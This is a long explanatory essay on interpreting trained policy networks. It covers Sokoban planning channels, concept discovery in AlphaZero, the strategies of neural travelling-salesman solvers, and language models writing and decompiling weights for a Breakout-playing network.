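The kernels between path channels shift values by one square. If a box on one square is due to move right, it will arrive on the next square, so the forward kernel writes "right" there too. The backward kernel does the reverse, starting from a target and marking the squares from which a box could reach it. Weaker kernels connect different directions and allow turns. Leaving out many details, one update of the value $p_d(s)$ for pushing a box off square $s$ in direction $d$ looks like this:

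$$p_d(s) \leftarrow f\Big(\alpha\,p_d(s-d) + \beta\,p_d(s+d) + \text{turns} - \gamma \sum_{d' \ne d} p_{d'}(s) + e_d(s)\Big).$$

Here $s-d$ is the square before $s$ in direction $d$ and $s+d$ is the square after it, so the first term extends a path forwards and the second extends it backwards. The sum makes the directions on a square compete until one is left. Taufeeque and colleagues call this a winner-takes-all mechanism, and it acts only on short-term channels. The term $e_d(s)$ comes from the board and is positive next to boxes and targets, where paths begin, and negative at obstacles. The function $f$ keeps the values within limits.

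The same kernels that extend a path also carry negative values along it. If a path runs into a wall, the negative value there spreads back along the path and erases its steps, starting with the last, which is a form of backtracking.

The following invented board shows the process. The agent is a, the box is b, the target is t, and # marks a wall. Walls also surround the board.

```
     A  B  C  D
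1    a  .  .  .
2    .  b  .  #
3    .  .  #  .
4    .  .  .  t
```

Pushing the box right to C2 would ruin the level, because C2 has walls on its right and below. The table follows the main values, with each path growing by one square per update:

| Update | Paths from the box | Paths from the target |
|---|---|---|
| Start | "right" and "down" at B2 | "right" at C4, "down" at D3 |
| 1 | "right" spreads to C2, "down" to B3 | "right" spreads to B4; "down" hits the wall at D2 and becomes negative there |
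| 2 | "right" hits the wall at D2 and becomes negative there; "down" turns into "right" at B4 and meets the path from the target | the negative value at D2 erases "down" at D3 |
| 3 | the negative value at D2 erases "right" at C2 | no change |
| 4 | "right" at B2 fades, so "down" wins there | no change |

The remaining plan is to push the box down from B2 and B3, then right from B4 and C4.

To push the box down from B2, the agent must first reach B1 and then step down, so an agent channel copies the "down" value from B2 to B1. Other kernels extend a path from the agent to B1. The next-action channels pick out the direction "right" on the agent's square, A1, and spread it over the whole board for the last part of the network to use. After each move, the new position of the agent or box cancels the step just completed.

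### Tests of the Sokoban account

Taufeeque and colleagues changed channel values at 10,000 moments of play and counted how often the agent made the different move they had chosen:

| Values changed | Success |
|---|---|
| Next-action channels, whole board | 99.7% |
| Next-action channels, agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Earlier probe for box movement | 82.5% |
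| Earlier probe for agent movement | 20.7% |

They explain the 53.2% by noting that agent-movement channels matter only when the agent is not pushing a box, and that they did not restrict the test to those moments. They also conclude that probes find a representation that predicts the agent's moves but does not cause them. This conclusion is too strong, because Bush and colleagues' interventions had high success rates and the difference between 86.3% and 82.5% is small. The channels do have a clear advantage for agent movement.

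While these interventions test what the channels mean, others test how the plan changes. On one large level, the researchers made the negative values near a wall positive, and the network's planned path then went through the wall. They also searched 512 levels for cases where part of a plan next to a square with a negative value lost more than half its strength in one step. Making that value positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels, but only 48.9% for short-term ones, where competition between directions also produces negative values.

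The account also implies that the network should choose whichever path connects first, because nothing in the channels measures a path's length. Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two half-drawn paths to a target, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares missing. It chose the longer path, but chose the shorter one when a third square was missing from the long path. A program that always took the shortest path would usually make the same choice as the network, but not in the first case.

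Knowing the mechanism also helped with larger boards. Plans fade as they get longer, and the original network fails on zigzag levels wider than 15 squares. Multiplying the kernels that maintain the plan by 1.2 raised the limit to 25 squares and let the network solve a different level at 40 by 40. The paper's main text gives the factor for that level as 1.4, but its appendix reports success with 1.2 and shows a plan stuck in a loop with 1.4. The last part of the network only fits the original board size, so a small classifier replaced it on all larger boards. The classifier picks the same move as the original part only 77.9% of the time.

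Four more networks trained from different random starting points had similar path channels and extension kernels, and most showed the same competition between directions.

### The distance from a working program

Taufeeque and colleagues call their account partial and list two behaviours it does not explain. The agent sometimes carries out part of the plan for one box, switches to another box and then returns to the first, which saves walking. They do not know how or when the network makes this switch. Moving the agent by one square or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle can also change which plan the agent follows, for no reason related to the best solution.

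A programmer who wanted to replace the network with code could turn the update rule above into a short program that finds routes for single boxes. The programmer would still have to invent the order in which to move the boxes, which is a large part of what makes Sokoban hard because one box can block another. The program would also need the strengths of the kernels, which decide between closely matched paths. The published kernels are averages over many slightly different ones, and the competition between paths is biased towards some directions. The simplified equations also leave out part of the network's memory, and replacing that part with its average value lowered the solve rate by 21%.

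Nobody has reported writing such a program and measuring how often its moves match the network's. The weights still explain how this policy finds a route, drops a bad one and turns the result into a move. None of the branching or scheduling programs explains a network's decisions in this way.

### AI agents set to make the same discoveries

In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) tested whether AI agents could repeat Bush and colleagues' work, which Chung co-authored. Their system, Station, simulates a research community in which six agents, based on models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, choose their own questions, run experiments and publish papers for one another. Du and Chung gave the agents the trained Sokoban network and asked them whether it forms plans. The agents had no web access and did not see the original paper's results.

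Du and Chung had divided those results into 11 findings. Station's reports contained an average of 8.33 of these findings (75.8%) over three runs, while two other research systems scored between 6.1% and 19.2%. Station's score fell to 57.9% without two features that encourage agents to stick with a question and reassess its value. A language model did the scoring. One of the Sokoban paper's authors checked six reports and agreed with the model on 64 of 66 judgements.

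The agents did best on the probing findings, some of which are fairly general, for example that a probe can read the plan from a small area. They did worse on the findings about interventions and how plans form, and they missed that the search runs from both ends. Their task did not include the path channels or kernels that Taufeeque and colleagues found.

Bush and colleagues' paper came out about a year before some of the models in Station did, so those models could have learned its results in training. But memory alone is unlikely to explain Station's result, because the other systems used some of the same models and scored low.

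### Finding unfamiliar concepts in AlphaZero

Bush and colleagues had to guess the right concepts before they could look for them. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) also relied on concepts guessed in advance. It found that many human chess concepts can be read from the network of AlphaZero, a chess program that Google DeepMind trained through self-play, without any human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people do not yet have.

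Unlike the Sokoban network, AlphaZero has a built-in search. Its network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and the search uses these to explore possible continuations. Schut and colleagues began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. For each position, they took the continuation that the search chose and several that it rejected. They assumed that some concept explains the choice and that the network represents it as a direction $v$ in its activations. If $z_t^+$ and $z_t^-$ are the activations after $t$ moves of the chosen and a rejected continuation, they solve

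$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^+ \ \ge\ v \cdot z_t^- \ \text{ for every } t .$$

Minimising $\lVert v \rVert_1$ keeps the number of activations involved small, as with the L1 penalties on weights. For concepts that the chosen continuation avoids, the inequality is reversed. Setting every entry of $v$ to zero would satisfy these conditions as written, so a working version also has to exclude that solution, for example by requiring a minimum difference.

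This produces many directions, most of them useless or already familiar, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters. The first tests whether a concept can be taught. For each concept, they collected other positions in which the same direction separates the chosen continuation from a rejected one. They then took an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final one on fewer than 20% of these positions, trained it on some of them and tested it on the rest. They kept the concept only if this training improved the early version's choices more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games did, which removed 97.6% of the concepts.

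The second filter tests novelty. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through the network. They kept a concept only if the main patterns in the activations from AlphaZero's games reconstructed its direction more accurately than those from human games, however many patterns they used. This removed another 27.1%. The test can show that a concept is less typical of human games, but a grandmaster might still know it and rarely have a chance to use it.

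### Four grandmasters before and after study

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the concepts. Each first solved four puzzles per concept, for three or four concepts. They next studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

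| Grandmaster | Before study | After study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Of the 13 concepts, scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error is too small for a simple average over 13 concepts, because these counts and a total gain of 11 puzzles imply a value of at least 0.3. The average gain is then at most about 2.8 standard errors above zero instead of seven, which is still some evidence of improvement, but much weaker.

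The design leaves other explanations open. The researchers split the puzzles randomly between the two tests, but with four puzzles per concept, one set could easily be harder than the other. They also had no comparison group that studied random AlphaZero positions, although they had made that comparison for the early version of AlphaZero. The grandmasters may therefore have learned only to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and call the study a proof of concept.

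One grandmaster went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four on a concept that combines improving one's own pieces with restricting the opponent's. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move weakens the defence of the opposing king, so White can later give up the queen and still come out ahead. The 2023 version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, also describes a failure on a concept that involved giving up material for space. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's move before studying but missed it in a later puzzle.

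Like the prediction test that Barez and colleagues propose, this experiment tests whether people can use an explanation. The explanation was a set of examples, so people could improve even though nobody had written down an algorithm. The concept itself remains a direction in a space of 16,384 activations and can't be used without the network. Schut and colleagues tried to describe one concept in words and arrived at "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board". A programmer could not write code from that phrase, because it does not specify which pieces to move or in which positions the plan works.

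## Routing policies for the travelling salesman problem

The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest tour that visits every city once and returns to its start. With 100 cities, there are more than $10^{155}$ possible tours. No known fast rule always finds the shortest one, so nobody knows in advance what a network trained on this problem has learned. Researchers have described parts of what three such networks do, and one group has copied two of them into programs that people can partly read.

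### Building a tour one city at a time

A routing policy starts at one city and keeps adding cities until none are left. At each step, it uses the map, the start city, the current city and the set of unvisited cities to give each city in that set a probability. In greedy mode, it moves to the city with the highest probability. An encoder turns each city's coordinates into a list of numbers, and a decoder uses these lists to choose the next city.

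AM (the Attention Model, 2019) and POMO (Policy Optimization with Multiple Optima, 2020) each have a large encoder that runs once per map and a decoder with a single layer. Reinforcement learning makes both more likely to repeat the moves of tours that were shorter than expected. AM chooses its own start city, while POMO builds tours from many start cities on each training map and compares the tours with one another.

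LEHD (light encoder, heavy decoder, 2023) has one encoder layer and six decoder layers, which process the start, current and unvisited cities again at every step. According to *Interpreting Neural Combinatorial Optimization via Evolving Programmatic Bottlenecks* (Duan, Guo and colleagues, 2026), LEHD learns to reproduce pieces of optimal tours city by city, with the length and direction of each piece chosen at random. AM and POMO are trained without optimal tours. LEHD therefore differs from them in both design and training, and either could cause a difference in behaviour.

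Askari, Teymourian and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers*, tested all three networks in greedy mode after training on 100 cities scattered uniformly over a square. The table shows the average gap, which is how much longer the tours were than the shortest ones:

| Test maps | AM | POMO | LEHD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 cities, uniform | 4.35% | 0.85% | 0.57% |
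| 100 cities, clustered | 41.40% | 7.00% | 1.49% |
| 1,000 cities, uniform | 34.82% | 51.84% | 3.21% |

### Features for boundaries, clusters and dividing lines

Narad, Boussioux and Wagner (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural TSP Solvers*, examined a network with the same design as AM. They trained it by reinforcement learning until its tours on 100 cities were about 99% optimal. Single units in a network often respond to several unrelated things, so they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes the first one's activations as a mixture of features. For a city with the internal numbers $x$, it computes

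$$z = xW_{\text{enc}}^\top + b, \qquad z' = \text{TopK}(z), \qquad \hat{x} = z'\,W_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

The first step gives every feature a score. TopK keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the rest to zero, and the last step computes $\hat{x}$ from what remains. Training makes $\hat{x}$ as close to $x$ as possible. Since only a few features can be active at once, each tends to stand for one recognisable thing. This autoencoder had four times as many features as $x$ has numbers, and about a tenth of them could be active for any city. After training on 100,000 maps, it rebuilt the activations almost perfectly.

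To interpret a feature, Narad and colleagues overlaid ten maps and coloured each city by how strongly the feature responded. Some features responded to cities on the convex hull, the ones a rubber band stretched around all the cities would touch. Others responded to dense clusters, or followed straight or curved lines that divide the map.

Narad and colleagues call their analysis "primarily correlational". They did not change any feature to see whether the network would choose a different city. The pictures also don't show whether a feature responds to a concept or only to a position. All the maps fill the same square, so cities on the hull usually lie near the square's edges, and a feature that responded only to being near an edge would look much the same as one that responded to the hull. A dividing line could likewise be a simple threshold on the coordinates.

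The encoder runs once per map, so even a genuine boundary feature would have the same value for a city throughout the tour. It would not be a step in a procedure, because a procedure has to determine when to visit each city. That happens in the decoder, which the autoencoder did not cover.

### Distances and two important numbers in LEHD

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Neural Combinatorial Optimization Models*, had already trained linear probes on AM, POMO and LEHD. One probe predicted the distance between the current city and an unvisited one. It explained none of the variation in distance when given the networks' first-layer inputs, but 25% for AM, 20% for POMO and 94% for LEHD when given the final activations. Letting the probe also multiply pairs of its inputs raised the figures for AM and POMO to 93% and 79%.

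Another probe had to distinguish the next city on the optimal tour from the nearest city when the two differ. Its score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen optimal move above a randomly chosen nearest-city move, so guessing gives 0.5. The probe scored 0.76 on AM and POMO and 0.86 on LEHD. All three networks therefore hold information that a rule based only on distance would lack.

Zhang and colleagues then looked at which of LEHD's 128 final numbers per city the probes relied on most, and found that numbers 31 and 97 stood out. They tested these by changing the network:

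| Numbers kept | Gap on 100 cities |
|---|---|
| All 128 | 0.57% |
| Only 31 and 97 | 0.65% |
| Only 21 and 123 | 183.80% |
| All except 31 and 97 | 60.43% |

The same two numbers were nearly enough on 1,000 cities, where the gap rose only from 3.17% to 3.56%. Askari and colleagues describe earlier studies of routing networks as "exclusively correlational", but this experiment is an intervention. It still explains little about how LEHD chooses a city. The network's last step computes each city's score as a weighted sum of these 128 numbers, and the experiment shows that two terms dominate that sum. The six decoder layers have already compared the cities by then.

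Such information can be useful without an explanation. In *Beyond Solving*, Narad, Boussioux and Wagner (2026) trained probes on a routing network for real roads to predict which stop a driver should drop to shorten the route most.

### A clockwise sweep between outer and inner cities

Askari and colleagues looked for a strategy in the tours. At each step, they drew a line from the start city to the current city and measured how far this line had turned from the tour's first edge. On average, the line turned clockwise for POMO and anti-clockwise for AM. LEHD had no preferred direction.

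A tour has the same length in both directions, so the problem favours neither. A network trained by reinforcement learning can therefore settle on one direction without losing reward. LEHD's training examples run in random directions, which should discourage a directional bias. Askari and colleagues instead suggest two other causes: the small decoders of AM and POMO, which can't re-examine the cities around the current one, and training on uniform maps. Their experiments do not distinguish between these explanations. They also tested the models on a related problem in which a vehicle with limited capacity makes several trips from a depot. POMO still moved clockwise on this problem, but AM switched to a weak clockwise tendency.

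The second part of the pattern concerns depth. Repeatedly removing the cities on the convex hull of those that remain divides the map into nested layers. Askari and colleagues grouped these layers into bins and counted how often a tour left the outermost bin, reached the inner half and came back. With four bins, for example, the sequence 1, 2, 4, 3, 1, 2, 1, 3, 1 contains two such trips, because bin 2 is not in the inner half. AM and POMO made many more of these trips than LEHD, especially on large maps.

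Some of the sweep follows from geometry. The shortest tour always visits the hull cities in order around the hull, so any good tour roughly circles the map. AM and POMO stand out for their fixed direction and frequent deep trips. The published results are averages over many maps, so they do not show how many tours follow the pattern.

### Clustered cities, retraining and rotated maps

A policy that keeps sweeping should do badly on clustered cities, because it would leave a cluster before finishing it and have to come back. This fits the large gaps of AM and POMO on clustered maps. AM's results on 500 uniformly scattered cities also fit. Its hull-order violation rate was only 0.96%, compared with 15.26% for LEHD, but its tours were 20.95% too long, compared with 1.62% for LEHD. AM kept to the large circuit around the map but joined the cities along the way inefficiently. POMO fits less well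 here, because its violation rate was 16.34%.

Askari and colleagues then retrained POMO on clustered maps. The new version made its trips between outer and inner layers within one cluster before moving to the next, and it still tended to turn the same way. They report that retraining improved performance on every kind of map. That is true for 500 cities, but not for 100:

| Test maps | POMO, uniform training | POMO, clustered training |
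|---|---|---|
| 100 cities, uniform | 0.85% | 3.18% |
| 100 cities, clustered | 7.00% | 2.61% |
| 500 cities, uniform | 34.01% | 24.56% |
| 500 cities, clustered | 43.54% | 24.71% |

Clustered training also reduced LEHD's gap on 1,000 uniformly distributed cities from 3.21% to 1.76%. LEHD does not sweep, so POMO's improvement may not have come from a change in its sweep.

Another experiment shows that the account is incomplete. A sweep measured from the first edge should produce the same tour if we rotate the map. Askari and colleagues rotated each map to six angles and compared the best and worst gaps. On 100 clustered cities, the average difference was 80 percentage points for AM, 11.6 for POMO and 2.4 for LEHD. AM's choices must therefore depend heavily on the map's orientation, although some rotations move cities outside the square used in training, which may explain part of the effect.

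### LEHD's next few moves

To find out whether the networks plan ahead, Askari and colleagues trained probes to predict their future moves, much as Bush and colleagues did for Sokoban. At each step, a probe scores every unvisited city using the network's activations for that city. The city with the highest score is its guess for where the network will be a given number of steps later. These are the results for LEHD's last layer on 100 cities:

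| Steps ahead | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 99.9% | 82.4% | 50.4% | 31.2% | 20.9% | 15.5% |
| Next city is not the nearest | 99.8% | 65.1% | 35.5% | 27.7% | 19.0% | 14.3% |

The first column is unsurprising, because LEHD computes its choice from the same numbers in a similar way. The second column shows that LEHD also holds information about the move after its next one. Accuracy for AM and POMO fell sharply beyond one step. The signal remains in the lower row, which excludes cases where LEHD goes to the nearest city. But Askari and colleagues do not report a probe that uses only the distances between cities, so some of the accuracy may come from routes through nearby cities being easy to guess.

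Interventions provide better evidence that LEHD uses this information. At each chosen step, Askari and colleagues took the network's second choice and recorded the route it would follow from there. They then used the probes' weights to change the activations of the cities two to five steps along that route, leaving those of both candidates for the next move unchanged. This shifted LEHD's preference towards its second choice. Random changes and changes to cities much further along the route had little effect.

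They got a similar result without probes by changing the map. They moved the later cities on the alternative route closer together to shorten that route, and LEHD's preference again shifted towards it. POMO's preference shifted much less. This test covered only steps where the second choice had a probability above 20%. In most cases, the network was almost certain of its first choice, so the evidence for planning comes from the less common close decisions.

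### Replacing the start city

The tour LEHD builds also has to end near the city where it began. Askari and colleagues replaced the encoder's description of the start city with that of a city already visited, then let the network complete the tour. They compared the new order of the remaining cities with the original order by finding the longest sequence that appears in both, allowing gaps. If the original order is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the new order is 1, 3, 4, 2, 5, that sequence is 1, 3, 4, 5, so the similarity is 4/5 = 0.8. They also compared the new order with the reverse of the original, which gives 2/5 = 0.4 in this example.

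The angle in the next table is the one between the true start and its replacement, as seen from the current city:

| Angle | LEHD, original order | POMO, original order | LEHD, reversed order | POMO, reversed order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–30° | 0.769 | 0.963 | 0.147 | 0.030 |
| 60–90° | 0.612 | 0.965 | 0.302 | 0.036 |
| 120–150° | 0.428 | 0.963 | 0.489 | 0.042 |
| 150–180° | 0.391 | 0.963 | 0.544 | 0.052 |

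When the replacement lies in the opposite direction, LEHD's new route is closer to the reverse of the old route than to the old route itself. This makes sense if LEHD visits distant cities first and leaves those near the start for the way back. Its training probably encourages this order, since it learns to reproduce segments of optimal tours between given endpoints. In another test, removing information about the current city changed the next move much more than removing information about the start. LEHD therefore seems to use the start to set the general direction and the current city to choose the next step.

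POMO's route hardly changes, so its sweep does not depend much on the encoder's representation of the start city. In the first half of AM's tour, by contrast, the similarity to the original order was only 0.380 at the largest angles, but the route did not reverse (0.261). AM and POMO use the start city differently, even though both may appear to sweep from it.

### What code for the sweep would need

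Suppose a programmer has to write POMO's policy from the description "sweep clockwise while moving between outer and inner layers". A small invented map shows how much this leaves open. Cities A (0, 0), B (0, 4), C (4, 4) and D (4, 0) form a square, with E (1, 2) and F (3, 2) inside it. One program sorts the cities by their clockwise angle around the centre of the square, and another sorts them by their angle as seen from the start, A:

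| Sweep around | Tour | Length |
|---|---|---|
| the centre | A, E, B, C, F, D, A | 16.9 |
| the start city | A, B, E, C, F, D, A | 18.3 |

Both tours go clockwise and both make two trips inwards, but they differ from the first move. To choose between such programs, the programmer would need to know:

- the point around which the policy sweeps, and how it makes its first move
- when it leaves the outer layer, how deep it goes and when it returns
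- how much extra distance it accepts to keep turning clockwise
- when it goes back for a city that the sweep has passed
- how its choices change when the map is rotated or the cities form clusters

Nobody seems to have written this program and measured how often it chooses the same city as POMO. The program would also have to do much better than always going to the nearest unvisited city, a simple rule that matches about 83% of the moves in the good tours Duan and colleagues analysed.

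### Fourteen programs and a neural router

Duan and colleagues came closest to a re-implementation. They distilled POMO and LEHD into collections of short programs, each of which scores the unvisited cities by its own rule. A neural network called the router decides how much weight each program gets at each step:

$$p(a) = w_1\,p_1(a) + w_2\,p_2(a) + \dots + w_M\,p_M(a).$$

Here $p(a)$ is the copy's probability of moving to city $a$, and $M$ is the number of programs. Program $m$ gives the city the probability $p_m(a)$ and has the weight $w_m$ at that step. Training adjusts the router to bring the mixture's probabilities closer to the original network's. Meanwhile, a language model rewrites programs using cases in which they had a high weight but chose the wrong city. It also adds programs for cases that all the existing ones get wrong, and the method removes programs that make little difference.

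Unlike the branching and scheduling programs fitted to an expert or to reward, these imitate a trained network. The copy of POMO for 100 cities has 14 programs. One of them amounts to this:

```python
def score(distance, isolation, progress):
    # isolation: distance from the candidate to its nearest unvisited neighbour
    return -distance + (1.5 + 2.0 * progress) * isolation
```

Suppose city A is 0.10 away with an isolation of 0.05, and city B is 0.25 away with an isolation of 0.12. At the start of the tour, A scores −0.025 and B scores −0.07, so the program ranks A higher. Three-quarters of the way through, A scores 0.05 and B scores 0.11, so it ranks B higher. An isolated city becomes more urgent later because returning for it would mean a long detour.

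Given the same state, the copy of POMO chose the same city as POMO 94.1% of the time, and the copy of LEHD matched LEHD 94.7% of the time. The best single programs that language models wrote for the same task matched POMO and LEHD 84.6% and 85.2% of the time, barely more than the nearest-city rule.

But the router is a neural network with about 845,000 parameters, and nobody has explained how it works. It represents each program by averaging its internal representations of the cities the program recommends. If a program strongly recommends one city, the router is in effect scoring that city, much as POMO's decoder does. The programs may then only propose cities, while the router chooses among them. In one experiment with fixed programs, reducing the router from two layers to one raised the gap to POMO from 10.03% to 16.33%. The programs also affect the gap, which was 16.02% with a fixed set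 designed by experts and 3.79% with the programs that the language model had improved.

The router can hide behaviour such as POMO's tendency to go clockwise. In a simpler version of the copy, eight programs use only features such as distances, local density and the cosine of the turning angle, which have the same values for a left turn and its mirror image. The programs therefore can't distinguish clockwise from anti-clockwise. If this copy also tends to go clockwise, the router must be the cause.

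Duan and colleagues also tested whether POMO responds to the concepts in the programs. They moved a city towards the middle of the unvisited cities without changing its distance from the current city. In 84% of cases, this reduced POMO's preference for the city compared with an equally large move that kept the city on the outside. The test used only states in which POMO and the copy agreed and the relevant program was important. In those states, the result shows that POMO favours cities on the outside early in the tour, which fits the boundary features in Narad and colleagues' network. Few other tests connect a written rule to the original policy's choices.

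The copy stops resembling POMO away from the training size. On 500 cities, its greedy tours were 14.6% shorter than POMO's. That makes it a better policy, but the programs therefore do not explain why POMO does so badly on large maps.

### Why this is harder than recovering breadth-first search

Georgiev and colleagues could take the concepts for breadth-first search from the algorithm itself, so they knew when their list was complete. A routing policy has no such algorithm to compare it with. Askari and colleagues found the sweep by looking at tours, and they cannot tell how many other rules they have missed.

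The inputs are also much harder to cover. The rule for breadth-first search needs only a four-row truth table, and other researchers have proved small networks correct by checking a finite number of cases. But cities can lie anywhere in the square, and moving one slightly can change the policy's choice. An account of the policy therefore needs exact numbers, such as the 1.5 and 2.0 in the program above, as well as the right concepts.

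Many different tours are almost equally short, so tour length is a poor guide to whether two policies follow the same rule. The copy of POMO disagrees with the original on 5.9% of moves, or about six per tour, yet when each policy tries many start cities and keeps its shortest tour, the copy's tours are only 0.07% longer. Comparing individual moves is more informative, but each different move also changes the later choices. If disagreements occurred independently, the two policies would produce the same tour only about once in 400 maps.

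A routing policy only approximates the shortest tour. Researchers can check a rule extracted from a network trained on breadth-first search against the correct answers, because a well-trained network gives those answers too. But an algorithm extracted from POMO has to reproduce the policy's mistakes, including tours of 1,000 cities that are 50% longer than optimal.

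## A Breakout-playing network turned into Python by language models

Two language models have translated a Breakout-playing network into Python programs that chose the same move as the network in every position researchers tried, even when that move was bad. Nobody has done this for a routing policy such as POMO. But the Breakout network was unusual because a language model wrote its weights directly, without any training.

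### Weights written in a single reply

In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at MIT (2026) asked OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra for a network that plays Breakout, the arcade game in which a paddle keeps a ball bouncing against rows of bricks. Astra had to give all the network's weights in one reply. It received the game's rules and source code but no tools, so it could not run code, play the game or test the network.

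This version of Breakout comes from MinAtar, a set of miniature Atari games on a grid of 10 by 10 squares. The network has an input for each square in each of six channels, which record different kinds of object. Two hidden layers of 32 units and six outputs, one per action, follow. Counting the constant that each unit adds to its sum, the total is

$$(600 \times 32 + 32) + (32 \times 32 + 32) + (32 \times 6 + 6) = 20{,}486 \text{ weights}.$$

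Astra's network scored 517.4 points on average over 1,000 games. Takehi and colleagues also trained networks of the same shape with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Those scored 15.8 after 100 million steps and 25.3 after 500 million. Honnibal (2026) points out in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* that on two other MinAtar games, Astra's networks outscored the PPO networks with the shorter training but not those with the longer training.

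Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) at the Alan Turing Institute began to replicate the results the day after they appeared. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, they had Astra write three more Breakout networks, which scored 514, 550 and 307. To check that Astra was not recalling a network from its training data, they invented two variants of the game, one with left and right swapped and one upside down. The networks Astra wrote for these variants averaged 515 on both, while a network it had written for the standard game scored 0.5 and 0.0 on them.

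They also asked several models for the same strategy as a Python program:

| Model | Release | Breakout score, Python program | Breakout score, written weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6.4 | 3.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 78.7 | 31.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 580.2 | 30.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 626.1 | 112.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 695.7 | 456.9 |

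Claude Opus 5.5, made by Anthropic, averaged 112.0 over three runs. Its one finished network scored 336, and the other two runs counted as zero because the model used up its output limit before writing any weights. Every model's program beat its networks, and Claude Opus 5 wrote a strong program but only a weak network. This suggests that the models first work out a strategy and then have trouble expressing it as weights.

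### From the weights back to code

Goworek and colleagues then reversed the process. They gave Astra's Breakout network to two agents, one based on Claude Opus 5.5 and the other on Astra, and asked each to translate it into Python independently. The agents received the weights, the architecture, the game's rules and source code, and a description of the inputs and outputs. They could do calculations on the weights in Python, but they were told not to simulate the game or run the network, or any layer of it, on an input. Opus 5.5 took about six minutes and Astra about four.

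Both programs chose the same action as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Over 1,000 games, the programs and the network had the same average score, 502.9. The agents worked from the network's weights rather than recorded moves, so this was not distillation.

The agents also described the same strategy, which matches the design Astra gave when it wrote the network. Only six of the 32 units in the first layer do anything. Two track which way the ball is moving, and four predict the column where it will land after bouncing off the walls. The second layer moves the paddle towards that column. Neither agent found any connection from the bricks, so the network ignores them and scores just by keeping the ball in play.

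Each square has its own input, so even a few units could predict a bounce by storing the ball's landing column as a weight from its square. Suppose the ball is in column 7, five rows above the paddle, and moving right. The columns run from 0 to 9, and the ball spends one extra step in the last column when it turns round. It will pass through columns 8, 9, 9, 8 and 7, so it lands in column 7, and a unit could store this as a weight of +7. If the paddle is in column 4 and its square has a weight of −4, the sum is +3, which means "move right". If the ball were moving left from the same square, it would land in column 2, and a unit for that direction would give 2 − 4 = −2, or "move left". The units that track direction would determine which sum is used.

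The verbal description is nearly enough for a programmer to write the policy:

```python
def choose_move(ball, direction, rows_left, paddle):
    # direction is 1 for right and -1 for left
    landing = ball + direction * rows_left
    if landing > 9:
        landing = 19 - landing
    if landing < 0:
        landing = -1 - landing
    if landing > paddle:
        return "right"
    if landing < paddle:
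        return "left"
    return "stay"
```

This code is an illustration, not one of the agents' programs. It covers only a falling ball, because the description doesn't specify what the paddle does while the ball is rising. The agents' programs must handle a rising ball as the network does, because they matched the network in every state.

The same two agents also decompiled weaker Breakout networks written by Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.5, which scored 336, 14 and 1 respectively. The resulting programs again matched every action tested. A program that merely played Breakout well would have failed this test on the two weakest networks. In another experiment, the agents were told nothing about the game. They inferred that the inputs form a 10-by-10 grid and still reproduced the output of Astra's network for every board position.

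### Why this network was easy to read

In the Breakout network from the MIT experiment, 815 of the 20,486 weights are nonzero. These have a median size of 10, and the largest is 1,000. In a network trained with PPO, nearly all the weights are nonzero, with a median size of 0.08 and none as large as 9.

Large weights make a unit behave like a switch. For example, a unit that applies the tanh function has an output between −1 and 1. Weighted sums of 0.08 and 0.16 give outputs of about 0.08 and 0.16, so the exact sum affects later calculations. Sums of 200 and 400 both give an output of 1. With sums this large, a reader only needs to know whether the sum is positive or negative, which corresponds to an `if` in a program. The units that choose the move in Astra's network have weights of 200 to 1,000 and always switch fully on or off. Those in Opus 5.5's network have weights of 3 and −3, and exact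 rules for them hold only in positions that can occur in a real game.

The network is therefore a program that Astra compiled into weights, much as Tracr mechanically compiles programs into transformer weights. The two agents recovered that program. GPT-5.6 Sol could also decompile Astra's network perfectly, although it cannot write a strong Breakout network itself.

In *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, Lehmann (2026) found the same pattern in 20 unpublished puzzle games. When language models could design their own networks, 93% of the weights were exactly zero, and 90% of the rest were small integers or powers of two. The four strongest models solved 68–90% of test episodes with these networks and 97–100% with ordinary Python programs. In a second experiment, where the architecture was fixed, further training with PPO destroyed most of the written networks' ability, as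 did random weight changes the same size as PPO's first update.

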